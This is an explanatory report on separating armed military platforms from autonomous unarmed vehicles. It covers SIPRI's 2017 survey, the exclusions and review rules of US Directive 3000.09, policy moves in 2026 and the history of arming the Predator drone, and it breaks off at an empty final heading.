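# Whether armed platforms can be separated from autonomous non-weapon military systems such as drones, trucks and submarines

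## What makes a military vehicle autonomous, armed or both

Armed forces use uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea to scout, carry supplies, survey the seabed and attack. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board, though a person may still steer it from a distance. Software now does much of the steering in many of these vehicles, and in some weapons it also helps choose targets. Most proposals for new rules concern the choice of targets. To restrict targeting by software without also restricting self-driving supply trucks and survey submarines, governments would need a distinction between armed and unarmed machines that remains accurate when the machines are in use and that outsiders can check.

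A military vehicle's platform is the vehicle itself, and its payload is whatever it carries for its task, such as cargo, a camera, a mine or a missile. An army truck with no driver aboard is unarmed when it carries crates of ammunition, because it cannot fire them. If a camera on a mast replaces the crates, the truck becomes a reconnaissance vehicle but is still unarmed. If it carries a missile launcher instead, it is an armed platform, even if a soldier steers it entirely by remote control and fires each missile by hand. The driving software could be identical in all three cases. Being armed and being autonomous are therefore independent properties, and the truck can have either, both or neither.

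Militaries often blur the distinction between "autonomous" and "unmanned". Ukraine's armed forces use "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In this usage, "autonomous" may mean only that a vehicle has no one aboard.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

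*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), offers a more useful definition of autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. Any physical machine that does this has to sense, decide and act. Sensors collect data and software interprets them, a control system chooses an action, and motors or a trigger carry it out. The control system can be as simple as a landmine's rule to detonate if the weight on top lies between two values, or it can use a map to compare routes to a goal.

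Experts disagree about what counts as autonomous. Some classify machines by the person's role: "in the loop" if the task cannot finish without human input, "on the loop" if a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in. Others classify machines by how well they handle uncertainty, as automatic, automated or autonomous, although the boundaries between these categories have proved hard to measure. Boulanin and Verbruggen prefer to look at which tasks a machine does alone. They call autonomy as a general attribute of a whole machine "imprecise, if not meaningless", because a machine may navigate by itself while an officer picks its targets, and the division of labour can change during a mission. They sort the tasks into five areas.

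Mobility is the most common autonomous function in military vehicles. In its simplest form, called follow-me, a truck tracks a radio signal or the heat of the vehicle in front. Most machines that makers advertise as self-navigating follow waypoints, which are coordinates that an operator has entered. A few plan their own route within speed and altitude limits that people set. Navigation is easier in the air and on the open sea than on land because there are fewer obstacles. In 2017, most land vehicles could drive themselves only over ground that somebody had already mapped. Mobility software is also needed when the radio link to the operator fails and the machine has to return to base or make an emergency landing on its own.

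Targeting software has existed since the 1970s. It compares sensor data with stored signatures, such as a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or a submarine's sound. It can rank the matches by fixed criteria, and it can also fire the weapon if its designers have connected it to the firing controls.

SIPRI uses "intelligence" to mean collecting and sorting information that may help a commander but does not directly guide a weapon. Its examples include robots that detect buried explosives, a sensor that locates the source of a shot, and an American warehouse patrol robot that gives each intrusion a "threat score". On the truck, this might be a program that flags a freshly disturbed patch of road. Interoperability means working with other machines or troops, from sharing sensor data to moving as a group. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, thirteen boats under one human supervisor identified,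 surrounded and harassed a vessel playing the enemy. Health management, the least common area, means that a machine maintains itself, for example by recharging its batteries or detecting an engine fault.

Nearly all of this would work as well on a truck carrying drinking water as on one carrying missiles. Even targeting software is found on unarmed machines. The MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance aircraft, carries no weapons, but its software detects and classifies targets, and crews can use the aircraft to mark a target for others to strike and to inspect the damage afterwards.

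### Who picks the target

The kill chain is strategists' term for the steps from finding and identifying a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The Triton helps find and identify targets and assess the results, but another platform carries out the attack. US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive, sets out the definitions. The White House ordered the Pentagon to update it in June 2026.

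If an officer marks four tanks on a screen and the driverless truck's missile launcher will fire only at those four, the truck carries a semi-autonomous weapon system. Software in such a system may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile, provided the operator decides which individual targets or which "specific target group" to engage. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So if the officer tells the launcher to attack any tank of a certain model on the far side of the river, the machine selects the targets, and the truck now carries an autonomous weapon system, one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. If the design lets the officer watch and break off an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is an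 operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, which is a kind of autonomous weapon under the directive, although people sometimes treat it as an intermediate class.

These definitions depend on how narrowly "group" is read, not on who drives the truck. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the American law and security journal *Just Security*, describes a case where this matters. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a target that a person selected.

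### What SIPRI counted in 2017

To find out how common each kind of autonomy was, Boulanin and Verbruggen also compiled a dataset of military systems, fielded or in development, from twelve countries that SIPRI ranks among the largest arms producers, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They included a system if it had an autonomous function in at least one of the five areas. Their evidence came from open sources, including trade guides, interviews, press releases and YouTube videos. They aimed for three independent sources per system but often had trouble finding them, and they graded the reliability of the sources they had.

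By April 2017 the dataset contained 381 systems: 195 unarmed, 175 armed and 11 whose status could not be established. It included 221 aircraft, 90 ground systems and 68 maritime systems. Development was complete for 225 systems. The counts by function follow, and one system can appear under several functions.

| Autonomous function | Unarmed systems | Armed systems | Armed status unknown | Total |
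|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 184 | 83 | 10 | 277 |
| Targeting | 23 | 130 | 1 | 154 |
| Intelligence | 42 | 11 | 3 | 56 |
| Interoperability | 25 | 30 | 0 | 55 |
| Health management | 26 | 16 | 0 | 42 |

Some 94 per cent of the unarmed systems could move by themselves in some way, compared with 47 per cent of the armed ones. The targeting row counts 130 armed systems, but its definition of "autonomy in targeting" includes software that only points things out. In 50 of these systems, a human used the software's advice to decide whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and the researchers could not tell which group the other 31 belonged to. Systems that could steer themselves were therefore several times more common in the sample than systems known to attack on their own.

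The dataset cannot show that autonomy reaches movement first and weapons later, because it is a snapshot. The selection criteria also shaped the result. The researchers excluded unarmed robots with no autonomous function, and since navigation is the most common such function, a very high share of the unarmed machines were almost certain to be self-navigating. Among armed systems, they counted air-defence installations and sentry guns, some of which do not move, and excluded cruise missiles and torpedoes, which steer themselves by design. They warned that the dataset was not comprehensive.

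The history in the same study partly contradicts that order. By 2017, some weapons that detect, select and attack targets on their own had been in use for decades. Most of them defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. The only offensive type known to do the same was the loitering weapon, a munition that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Most ground vehicles still needed a map made in advance to drive themselves. If there is a general order, it applies to vehicles that move among people and not to guns that shoot down missiles over the sea.

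These figures are now dated. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, found more producers and a greater variety of them in its 2022 survey, *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. The survey covered only weapon systems, so it does not update the comparison with unarmed machines, and no later count seems to have done so. The technology has also changed since 2017, when machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experiments. By 2026, automatic target recognition was routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

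### Why transport and reconnaissance are expected to come first

Officials and engineers tend to expect autonomy in scouting and transport before autonomy in attack, and they usually cite casualties first as the reason. In 2022 Robert Sadowski, then the US Army's chief roboticist for ground vehicles, argued for robot scouts by saying that "commanders trade soldiers, their lives, for information" (Government Executive, *The Near Future of Military Autonomy Isn’t Robotanks, It's ‘Microservices’*). The same reasoning applies to people driving supply trucks on roads the enemy watches.

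Concern for soldiers' lives also extends to combat crews. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for pulling people back from the front generally. They cite the rescue of two crew members from an American F-15E strike aircraft shot down over Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. This concern explains why an army wants uncrewed vehicles, but not why the unarmed ones should come first.

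Mistakes by unarmed vehicles are often easier to put right than mistakes by weapons. A recovery team can fetch a supply truck that misreads a track and ends up in a ditch, but a launcher that fires on a school bus it has mistaken for a tank does harm that nobody can undo. A heavy truck can also kill, so the difference is clearest in low-speed logistics inside a closed site. Cory Clothier, an engineer at the consultancy Stantec, recommended that use at the same 2022 event and thought the technology could already manage it. Jean-Charles Lede of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that small aids, such as lane-keeping, let troops verify that the software works and get used to relying on it. He was describing a way into wider use of autonomy, and an army that follows his advice will have soldiers readier to accept the next autonomous function, whether or not it involves a weapon.

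Legal objections also apply mostly to weapons. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. The software that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined could do little to help attackers meet these duties beyond ignoring objects that did not match its target library. It could not detect whether civilians stood next to a tank, and only one system, a South Korean sentry robot since retired, could recognise raised arms as surrender. These duties do not apply to the steering software of a truck that only drives, because the truck does not attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen accordingly treat navigation as a function that armed forces can automate without significant legal or ethical risk, even on a weapon system.

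These arguments describe a preference that armies can drop. On 1 October 2026 the acting US Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists resupply boats and reconnaissance among them, alongside "autonomous fires" ("fires" is the army's term for artillery and missiles).

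### Three places to draw a line

A rule could separate the machines by whether the vehicle carries a weapon, as the US directive does when it excludes unarmed platforms from its scope. Such a rule is attractive because a weapon is a physical object, often a visible one. Using only open sources, SIPRI determined whether a system was armed in all but 11 of 381 cases. But SIPRI was classifying types of machine, and a brochure doesn't show whether a particular truck is carrying a weapon on a given day. SIPRI included unarmed systems in its study partly because someone could arm them later. The rule would also treat as harmless the Triton and the other unarmed systems in the dataset whose software finds targets for someone else to strike.

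If the line is drawn by function, it depends on whether software chooses the targets. The US classes of weapon follow this approach, and the diplomatic debate in Geneva likewise defines autonomous weapons "by what they do rather than what they look like", as the Turkish broadcaster A News put it. An armed truck would fall on one side if an officer chose each target and on the other if the truck chose its own. This distinction is much closer to what worries people, but it is also much harder to observe. For 31 of the 130 armed systems with targeting software, the SIPRI researchers could not establish whether the system was able to attack on its own. Specialists also disagree about individual weapons. Just Security relays reports that the Russian V2U drone can complete the whole kill chain without an operator, while CSIS considers it the closest anyone has come to true end-to-end autonomy on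 a platform, which it says nobody has yet fielded. The software that chooses the targets may not even be on the vehicle. Bondar and Mande point out that software which assigns targets to many drones at once can operate at a level above all of them, in which case an inspector could take the truck apart and find only a launcher that follows instructions.

A final option is to draw the line by authority, meaning who may order or permit an attack, whatever the machine can do. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. It therefore reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous weapon, by design and by standing procedure. The US definition allows this, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only what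 an operator has selected, even if it is capable of more. A line based on authority also covers the unarmed scout, because someone has to permit the strike that its pictures lead to. However, a change of orders, perhaps with a change of software settings, can move the line overnight without changing how the vehicle looks. The line is also hardest to maintain when time is short. The defensive weapons in the SIPRI study switch to attacking by themselves when a missile is coming in too fast for a person to respond. A supervisor may be watching, but the human decision that counts is the earlier one to allow that mode.

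## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023 and seems to have published no later version. The directive is an internal order that binds the armed services and the Pentagon's own offices, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It uses all three ways of drawing a line, by weapon, by function and by authority. It covers armed platforms but not unarmed ones, and whether a platform needs approval from senior officials depends on what its software does and what its owners intend to let it do.

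### What falls outside the directive

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use in combat. It applies to lethal and non-lethal force, including non-physical force such as some kinds of jamming. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms (whether a person or software steers them), mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers onto the target by hand, cyber capabilities, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The department added this last exclusion in 2023.

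These exclusions do not depend on how autonomous a system is. The directive excludes mines, which attack with no operator involved, but covers a missile launcher that waits for an officer to pick each target. The glossary does not define "armed" or "unarmed", and it refers the reader to the department's general dictionary of military terms for "weapon system". The missing definitions hardly matter for a truck with or without a gun. They matter more for a vehicle that lays mines, because the directive excludes the mines and leaves open whether the vehicle counts as armed. Target-recognition software is another doubtful case. When it points out possible targets to a missile launcher's operator, it performs one of the functions that the directive lists for semi-autonomous weapons, but the same program on an unarmed scout is outside the directive.

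### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". An officer exercises some judgment before any target appears by deciding what the weapon may search for, where and for how long, so the judgment need not come at the moment of firing.

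The surrounding paragraphs partly define the phrase. The services must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the machine will do, and switch its functions on and off.

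Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been "in the loop". That phrase does not occur in the directive, and the description fits semi-autonomous weapons but not autonomous ones. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time of the 2023 revision, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and foreign leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had dropped "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The change has no practical effect because the glossary now defines an operator as a person.

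### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice unless an exemption covers it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and settled a preliminary design, so a laboratory can build and test an autonomous gun without either approval. Fielding means operational use, including that of prototypes.

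Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring the weapon in service. Engineers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

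A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change so much that its approval no longer covers it. Both reviews are also required when a modification makes an ordinary weapon autonomous, unless an exemption applies. A software update alone can therefore trigger a review, provided somebody in the department recognises the change as substantial.

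Neither review amounts to a ban. When the revised text was released in 2023, Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense, a trade news site. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 text lacks this exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of their weapons.

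Outsiders know little about how often the process has run. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) cited that statement because the department was still not discussing the matter four years later. The public record does not show whether the services had built no weapons of the relevant kind or whether the exemptions had covered all the ones they built.

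### One truck under the rules

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against equipment such as missiles, when an attack is too urgent or too large to handle otherwise;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment;
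- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews. The under secretary for acquisition must also ensure that the department's purchasing guidance requires a record of why an exemption applies.

A self-driving supply truck shows how the exclusions and exemptions fit together.

| Version of the truck | Does the directive apply? | Senior review under the 2023 text? | Senior review under the 2012 text? |
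|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | No | No | No |
| With a gun that a soldier aims and fires remotely | Yes | No | No, if the gun cannot choose new targets after link loss |
| With a supervised gun that shoots down drones by itself | Yes | No, if it meets paragraph 1.2.d.(3) | Yes |
| With a gun free to select ground targets | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes, twice |

The directive does not apply to the truck as long as it carries only cargo, so the truck does not need approval as a weapon. The Pentagon's 2020 general ethical principles for AI still cover the driving software.

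If mechanics bolt a machine gun to the truck's roof and a soldier several kilometres away aims and fires it over a video link, the truck becomes an armed platform. The gun fires only at what the soldier selects, so it fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch puts remotely operated armed drones in the same class. The directive therefore applies but does not require senior review. The exemption would lapse if the gun had a second mode in which the army intended it to choose targets.

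Now the army adds a radar and software that detects approaching drones and shoots them down without a soldier's approval, though a soldier watches a screen and can stop the gun. This is an autonomous weapon system, but the army can develop and field it without senior review if it meets the conditions in paragraph 1.2.d.(3). The vehicle must be remotely piloted or autonomous, as the truck is. It must also be "operationally deployed", so a truck on a supply run qualifies and one parked at a depot at home may not. The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment rather than people, and this includes drones. The gun must be defending the truck and be operator-supervised.

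Under the 2012 text, an anti-drone gun on an uncrewed truck would have needed both reviews, because the exemption for supervised defences covered only installations and platforms with people in them. The legal and security publication Lawfare called the 2023 revision "substantively not that different from the original". That may be fair for most weapons, but the revision removed the main check on an uncrewed truck with an anti-drone gun.

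Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) is also looser in one respect than the exemption for crewed vehicles. A supervised gun on a crewed vehicle is exempt only when it intercepts an attack that is time-critical or comes in overwhelming numbers. A gun that defends an uncrewed truck doesn't have to meet this condition, so on a literal reading it could shoot at a single drone that was only scouting. The paragraph limits targets to materiel, meaning equipment, but not to uncrewed machines, so it may also allow the gun to fire on an enemy pickup with soldiers inside. An army lawyer could argue that a gun that fires on approaching vehicles is still only defending the truck. The 2012 text banned "selecting humans as targets", which left much the same doubt about vehicles with people inside.

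In the last version, the gun is also used to attack. The army loads the signatures of tanks and artillery pieces, and the truck drives forward and fires at whatever matches. No exemption applies, so the army needs approval before development and again before fielding. It needs this approval even if a soldier watches the screen and can stop each attack, because supervision qualifies a weapon for exemption only if the weapon is defensive.

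Switching an exempt weapon from shooting at drones to shooting at tanks might take only a new target library and a new order, but it requires the senior officials' approval. The directive makes the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations by region or function, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without that approval.

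### When the radio link fails

An uncrewed platform can lose communication with its operator because of jamming, damage or a hill in the way, which is known as link loss. The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that, when communications failed or deteriorated, a semi-autonomous weapon on such a platform could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The truck's gun could finish an attack on a tank that the soldier had marked, but it could not then choose another target itself.

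The 2023 text has no such sentence, but other paragraphs preserve much of its effect. A gun that is meant to start choosing targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the commander's limits must break off or get input from the operator, and without a link it can only break off. The glossary also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and designers must minimise the chance and consequences of failures.

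The old rule was not absolute, because it appeared in the paragraph describing which weapons could skip senior review. On that wording, a service that wanted its gun to keep choosing targets after link loss could still have asked for approval. Both versions of the directive require senior review for such a gun, but the 2012 version gave engineers a plain instruction to design and test against, which since 2023 they have had to work out from the definitions. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission.

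Losing the radio link is a harder problem for the gun that shoots down drones. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let the operator intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and lost communications can cause a failure. On a strict reading, a gun that keeps firing when nobody can stop it is no longer supervised, so it falls outside paragraph 1.2.d.(3) and needs senior review. But an enemy who sends drones may well jam the radio too, and a gun that shuts down under jamming would leave the truck defenceless when the drones arrive. The directive does not resolve this conflict. Neither version covers whether the truck should halt, turn back or drive on, because that is a matter of steering.

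### The argument over the standard

The vagueness of "appropriate" is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the setting, the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A soldier who had to approve every shot at a swarm of drones would be too slow to save a truck under attack, but should take more time than that when deciding whether to fire at a building in a town. A single rule for both cases would either make the gun useless against the swarm or allow reckless fire in the town.

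Some supporters value the directive's review procedure more than its wording. In 2023 the department added a flow chart of the review process and a working group that advises the services on whether a weapon needs review. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the additions would help officials who develop robotic weapons, and pointed out that the revision imposed no major new limits. But Human Rights Watch judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

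Many campaigners would prefer a requirement of "meaningful human control". Just Security finds that phrase equally ambiguous and proposes a narrower change, which is to keep the directive's definitions but explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. Replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" would indeed settle little. The more serious problem is that officials of the same department decide what is appropriate case by case and publish neither their decisions nor their reasons. Courts gave "reasonable care" a fairly definite meaning by deciding cases in public over a long period. The senior reviews have produced no comparable record, so an outsider cannot predict how much judgment the reviewers would require for the truck's gun, or find out afterwards how much they accepted.

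### The rules in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the armed forces decide what to fire at. It did not release the text, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the agency's account. The doctrine states that humans currently initiate actions, predicts a move towards systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

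The passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a forecast and not a permission. A weapon that selected its own targets would still need senior review under the 2023 directive unless an exemption applied. But the doctrine also describes future AI that compares target data from several platforms, and such software may not belong to any particular weapon. The directive's exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems could then apply to it. The CSIS study *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon took that advice, an unarmed truck whose camera fed such software might become part of a weapon system.

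The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon an occasion to decide the point. It required the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and called for a review every year after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes faster adoption of AI, testing, and limits on suppliers' power to disable systems that the military uses. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have appeared in public by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it.

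The fate of the exclusion for unarmed platforms is therefore unknown. NSPM-11 contains no instruction to remove or keep it. The 2023 wording is the latest publicly available, and a yearly review will give the department opportunities to change what is excluded.

Some members of Congress want a rule that the department cannot rewrite alone. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

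Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has shortened some of the ordinary checks that remain for exempt weapons. On 28 September he signed a memo on counter-drone equipment, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, avoids extensive review. A drone-detecting microphone on the supply truck would therefore get little scrutiny, while the gun that shot the drones down, already exempt from senior review, would get a fast legal review.

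The quality of such checks also depends on the people who carry them out. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included weapons and tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects told the GAO that their requirements did not match the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

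Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The GAO also compared them with the 2021 tenets, which are guidance, rather than with Directive 3000.09. The answers about monitoring are still relevant to the directive, because senior reviewers have to confirm that a monitoring system is in place before a weapon enters service.

Hegseth's largest proposal is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would reorganise the forces that use these machines. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that he announced it on 30 September and that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission, to build and sustain "scalable,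 cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver "persistent combat power". The mission does not separate armed from unarmed systems. Nor does the Army's guidance for the project, which National Law Review reports creates autonomous units in supply and engineering as well as in armour and artillery.

Under these plans, the new command would handle both supply trucks and missile launchers. The unarmed truck would remain outside Directive 3000.09, but the same headquarters would be responsible for the armed version and could have an interest in converting one into the other. The memo does not specify which units or vehicles the command would control, and the command may not be created in this form. National Law Review argues that the president can create it under existing law but that its special buying powers may need legislation, whereas Vincent reports that the command itself must be authorised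 by statute. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress looked doubtful. The project's leaders wrote in the November memo that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if legislation does not pass.

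## The Predator: a reconnaissance aircraft that was given missiles

The Predator began as an unarmed American surveillance aircraft and fired its first missile in combat seven years after its first flight. The US Air Force armed it more than a decade before Directive 3000.09 was issued. The fullest account is Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011), which draws on interviews with participants and on programme documents. It is not an official history, and its publisher, an institute founded by the Air Force Association, promotes air power. Its enthusiasm for the project therefore calls for more caution than its dates and technical details.

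The Californian company General Atomics developed the Predator from an earlier drone, the Gnat 750, and first flew it on 3 July 1994. Strickland, who was the CIA director's staff officer for the project, calls it America's first operational long-endurance drone in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone*. The Predator had a small piston engine, a 49-foot (15-metre) wingspan and a cruising speed of 80 knots (about 150 km/h). A turret under the nose held daylight and infrared cameras, and a pilot and a sensor operator controlled the aircraft from a ground station. The Air Force called it the RQ-1, with the R standing for reconnaissance.

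Even so, the wings had hardpoints, reinforced places for attaching payloads, and the company's president, Thomas Cassidy, had expected from the start that some would be weapons. After the United States signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, Congress had given the Pentagon's joint drone office authority only over "nonlethal" drones, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. But that limit applied to the office, not the aircraft, and in 1998 the Air Force took full control of the Predator.

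### The laser designator

During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, Predators could fly below the clouds and find Serbian vehicles, but strike aircraft pilots could not see the video, so controllers had to describe hills and buildings to them by radio. On 14 April the Air Force told Big Safari, an office that modified aircraft quickly and skipped most of the usual purchasing steps, to put a laser designator on the Predator within three weeks. A designator shines a laser on a target, and a guided bomb or missile steers towards the reflection.

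Big Safari replaced the Predator's normal camera turret with one that the Navy was already buying for its helicopters. A modified Predator flew over a test range on 4 May, a day before the deadline, and its laser hit the right spot. The nose wheel collapsed on landing and damaged the turret, which delayed the team by eight days. On 2 June, a sensor operator used a Predator over Kosovo to track a Serbian military vehicle into a building. The operator pointed the laser at the building, and an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it.

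The Predator's crew could now guide another aircraft's bomb onto a target as well as report it. The Predator still carried no weapon, so a rule that covered only weapons would not have applied to the change. The change was also easy to undo. After the war, Air Combat Command, which ran the Predators, removed the designators and stored them because there was no official requirement for them. General John Jumper, who took over the command in February 2000, was furious when he found out.

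### Fitting the missile

On 21 June 2000 Jumper chose the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile, and told Big Safari to plan how to fit it to the Predator. The missile weighed about 100 pounds (45 kg) and homed on a laser spot, and the Army had thousands in stock. In July Jumper approved $3 million for the work. He wanted a test launch within 120 days, and Cassidy had told him two months would be enough.

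At first nobody knew whether firing a Hellfire would throw such a light aircraft into a spin or scorch its tail. Engineers calculated that the missile would be 16 feet past the nose within a quarter of a second, so its exhaust would do little harm. The wing was a bigger problem. Each hardpoint could bear 100 pounds, and the missile left none of that for a launcher, so General Atomics designed new ribs and brackets to strengthen the wing. The team also needed a single-rail version of the four-missile launcher used on helicopters. A spring on the rail held the missile back until its motor was pushing with 600 pounds of force. The engineers had to lower that threshold to about 235 pounds because the launch might otherwise have torn the wing off.

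Software had to connect the missile's circuits to the flight control computer and to a new turret that combined the cameras with a laser. The missile's software also had to change, because it was designed for launch from a helicopter below 2,000 feet, and the Predator normally flew at about 15,000 feet.

Lawyers held up the work more than once. A rule that required approval from Congress for new projects stopped it for ten days. Big Safari was also forbidden to attach a missile to a complete Predator until the Pentagon had decided whether the result would break the 1987 treaty. The engineers therefore took the wings off a Predator and propped them on sawhorses. They mounted a launcher and a test missile on one wing and ran wires from it to the computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all they could, and then waited nine and a half weeks for a ruling. An inspection of the Air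 Force's complete aircraft in November 2000 would have found no armed Predator, although much of the engineering was finished.

Permission came on 22 December, and work resumed on 2 January 2001. Three weeks later the team fired an inert Hellfire from a Predator chained to a concrete pad and hit a tank three miles away. They fired another from a Predator in flight on 16 February. On 21 February a Predator fired a live missile and guided it with its own laser, eight months after Jumper's order.

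The CIA was now interested in killing Osama bin Laden, but the aircraft was not yet much use for that. The Hellfire's warhead concentrated its blast to pierce armour. When the team fired missiles into a mock-up of bin Laden's house, the missiles went through the wall and burrowed into the ground, so anyone inside who was not very close to the impact would probably have survived. The team began asking the Army whether the missile could be made to scatter fragments.

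Later weapons took less time to add. In September 2002 the Air Force ordered a version with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to deter Iraqi fighters, and the system was on its way to Kuwait 56 days after General Atomics got the contract.

### Control from another continent

A Predator took off and landed under a direct radio link, and its crew switched to a satellite link once it was about 150 miles away. For unarmed flights over Afghanistan in September 2000, Big Safari had one team launch and land the aircraft in Uzbekistan while another crew flew the missions from a different country, more than 3,000 miles from Afghanistan but within reach of the satellite the aircraft used.

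For armed flights, officials preferred not to have the ground station in a third country. A consultant to Big Safari worked out how to send the signals through a satellite over south-west Asia to an antenna in Europe, and then by fibre-optic cable to the United States. Other experts said it would never work. According to Breaking Defense, the crew saw the video about a second late. The engineers built the link to keep people in control of the aircraft from thousands of miles away, and it was as useful for surveillance as for firing missiles.

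### Whether it was a cruise missile

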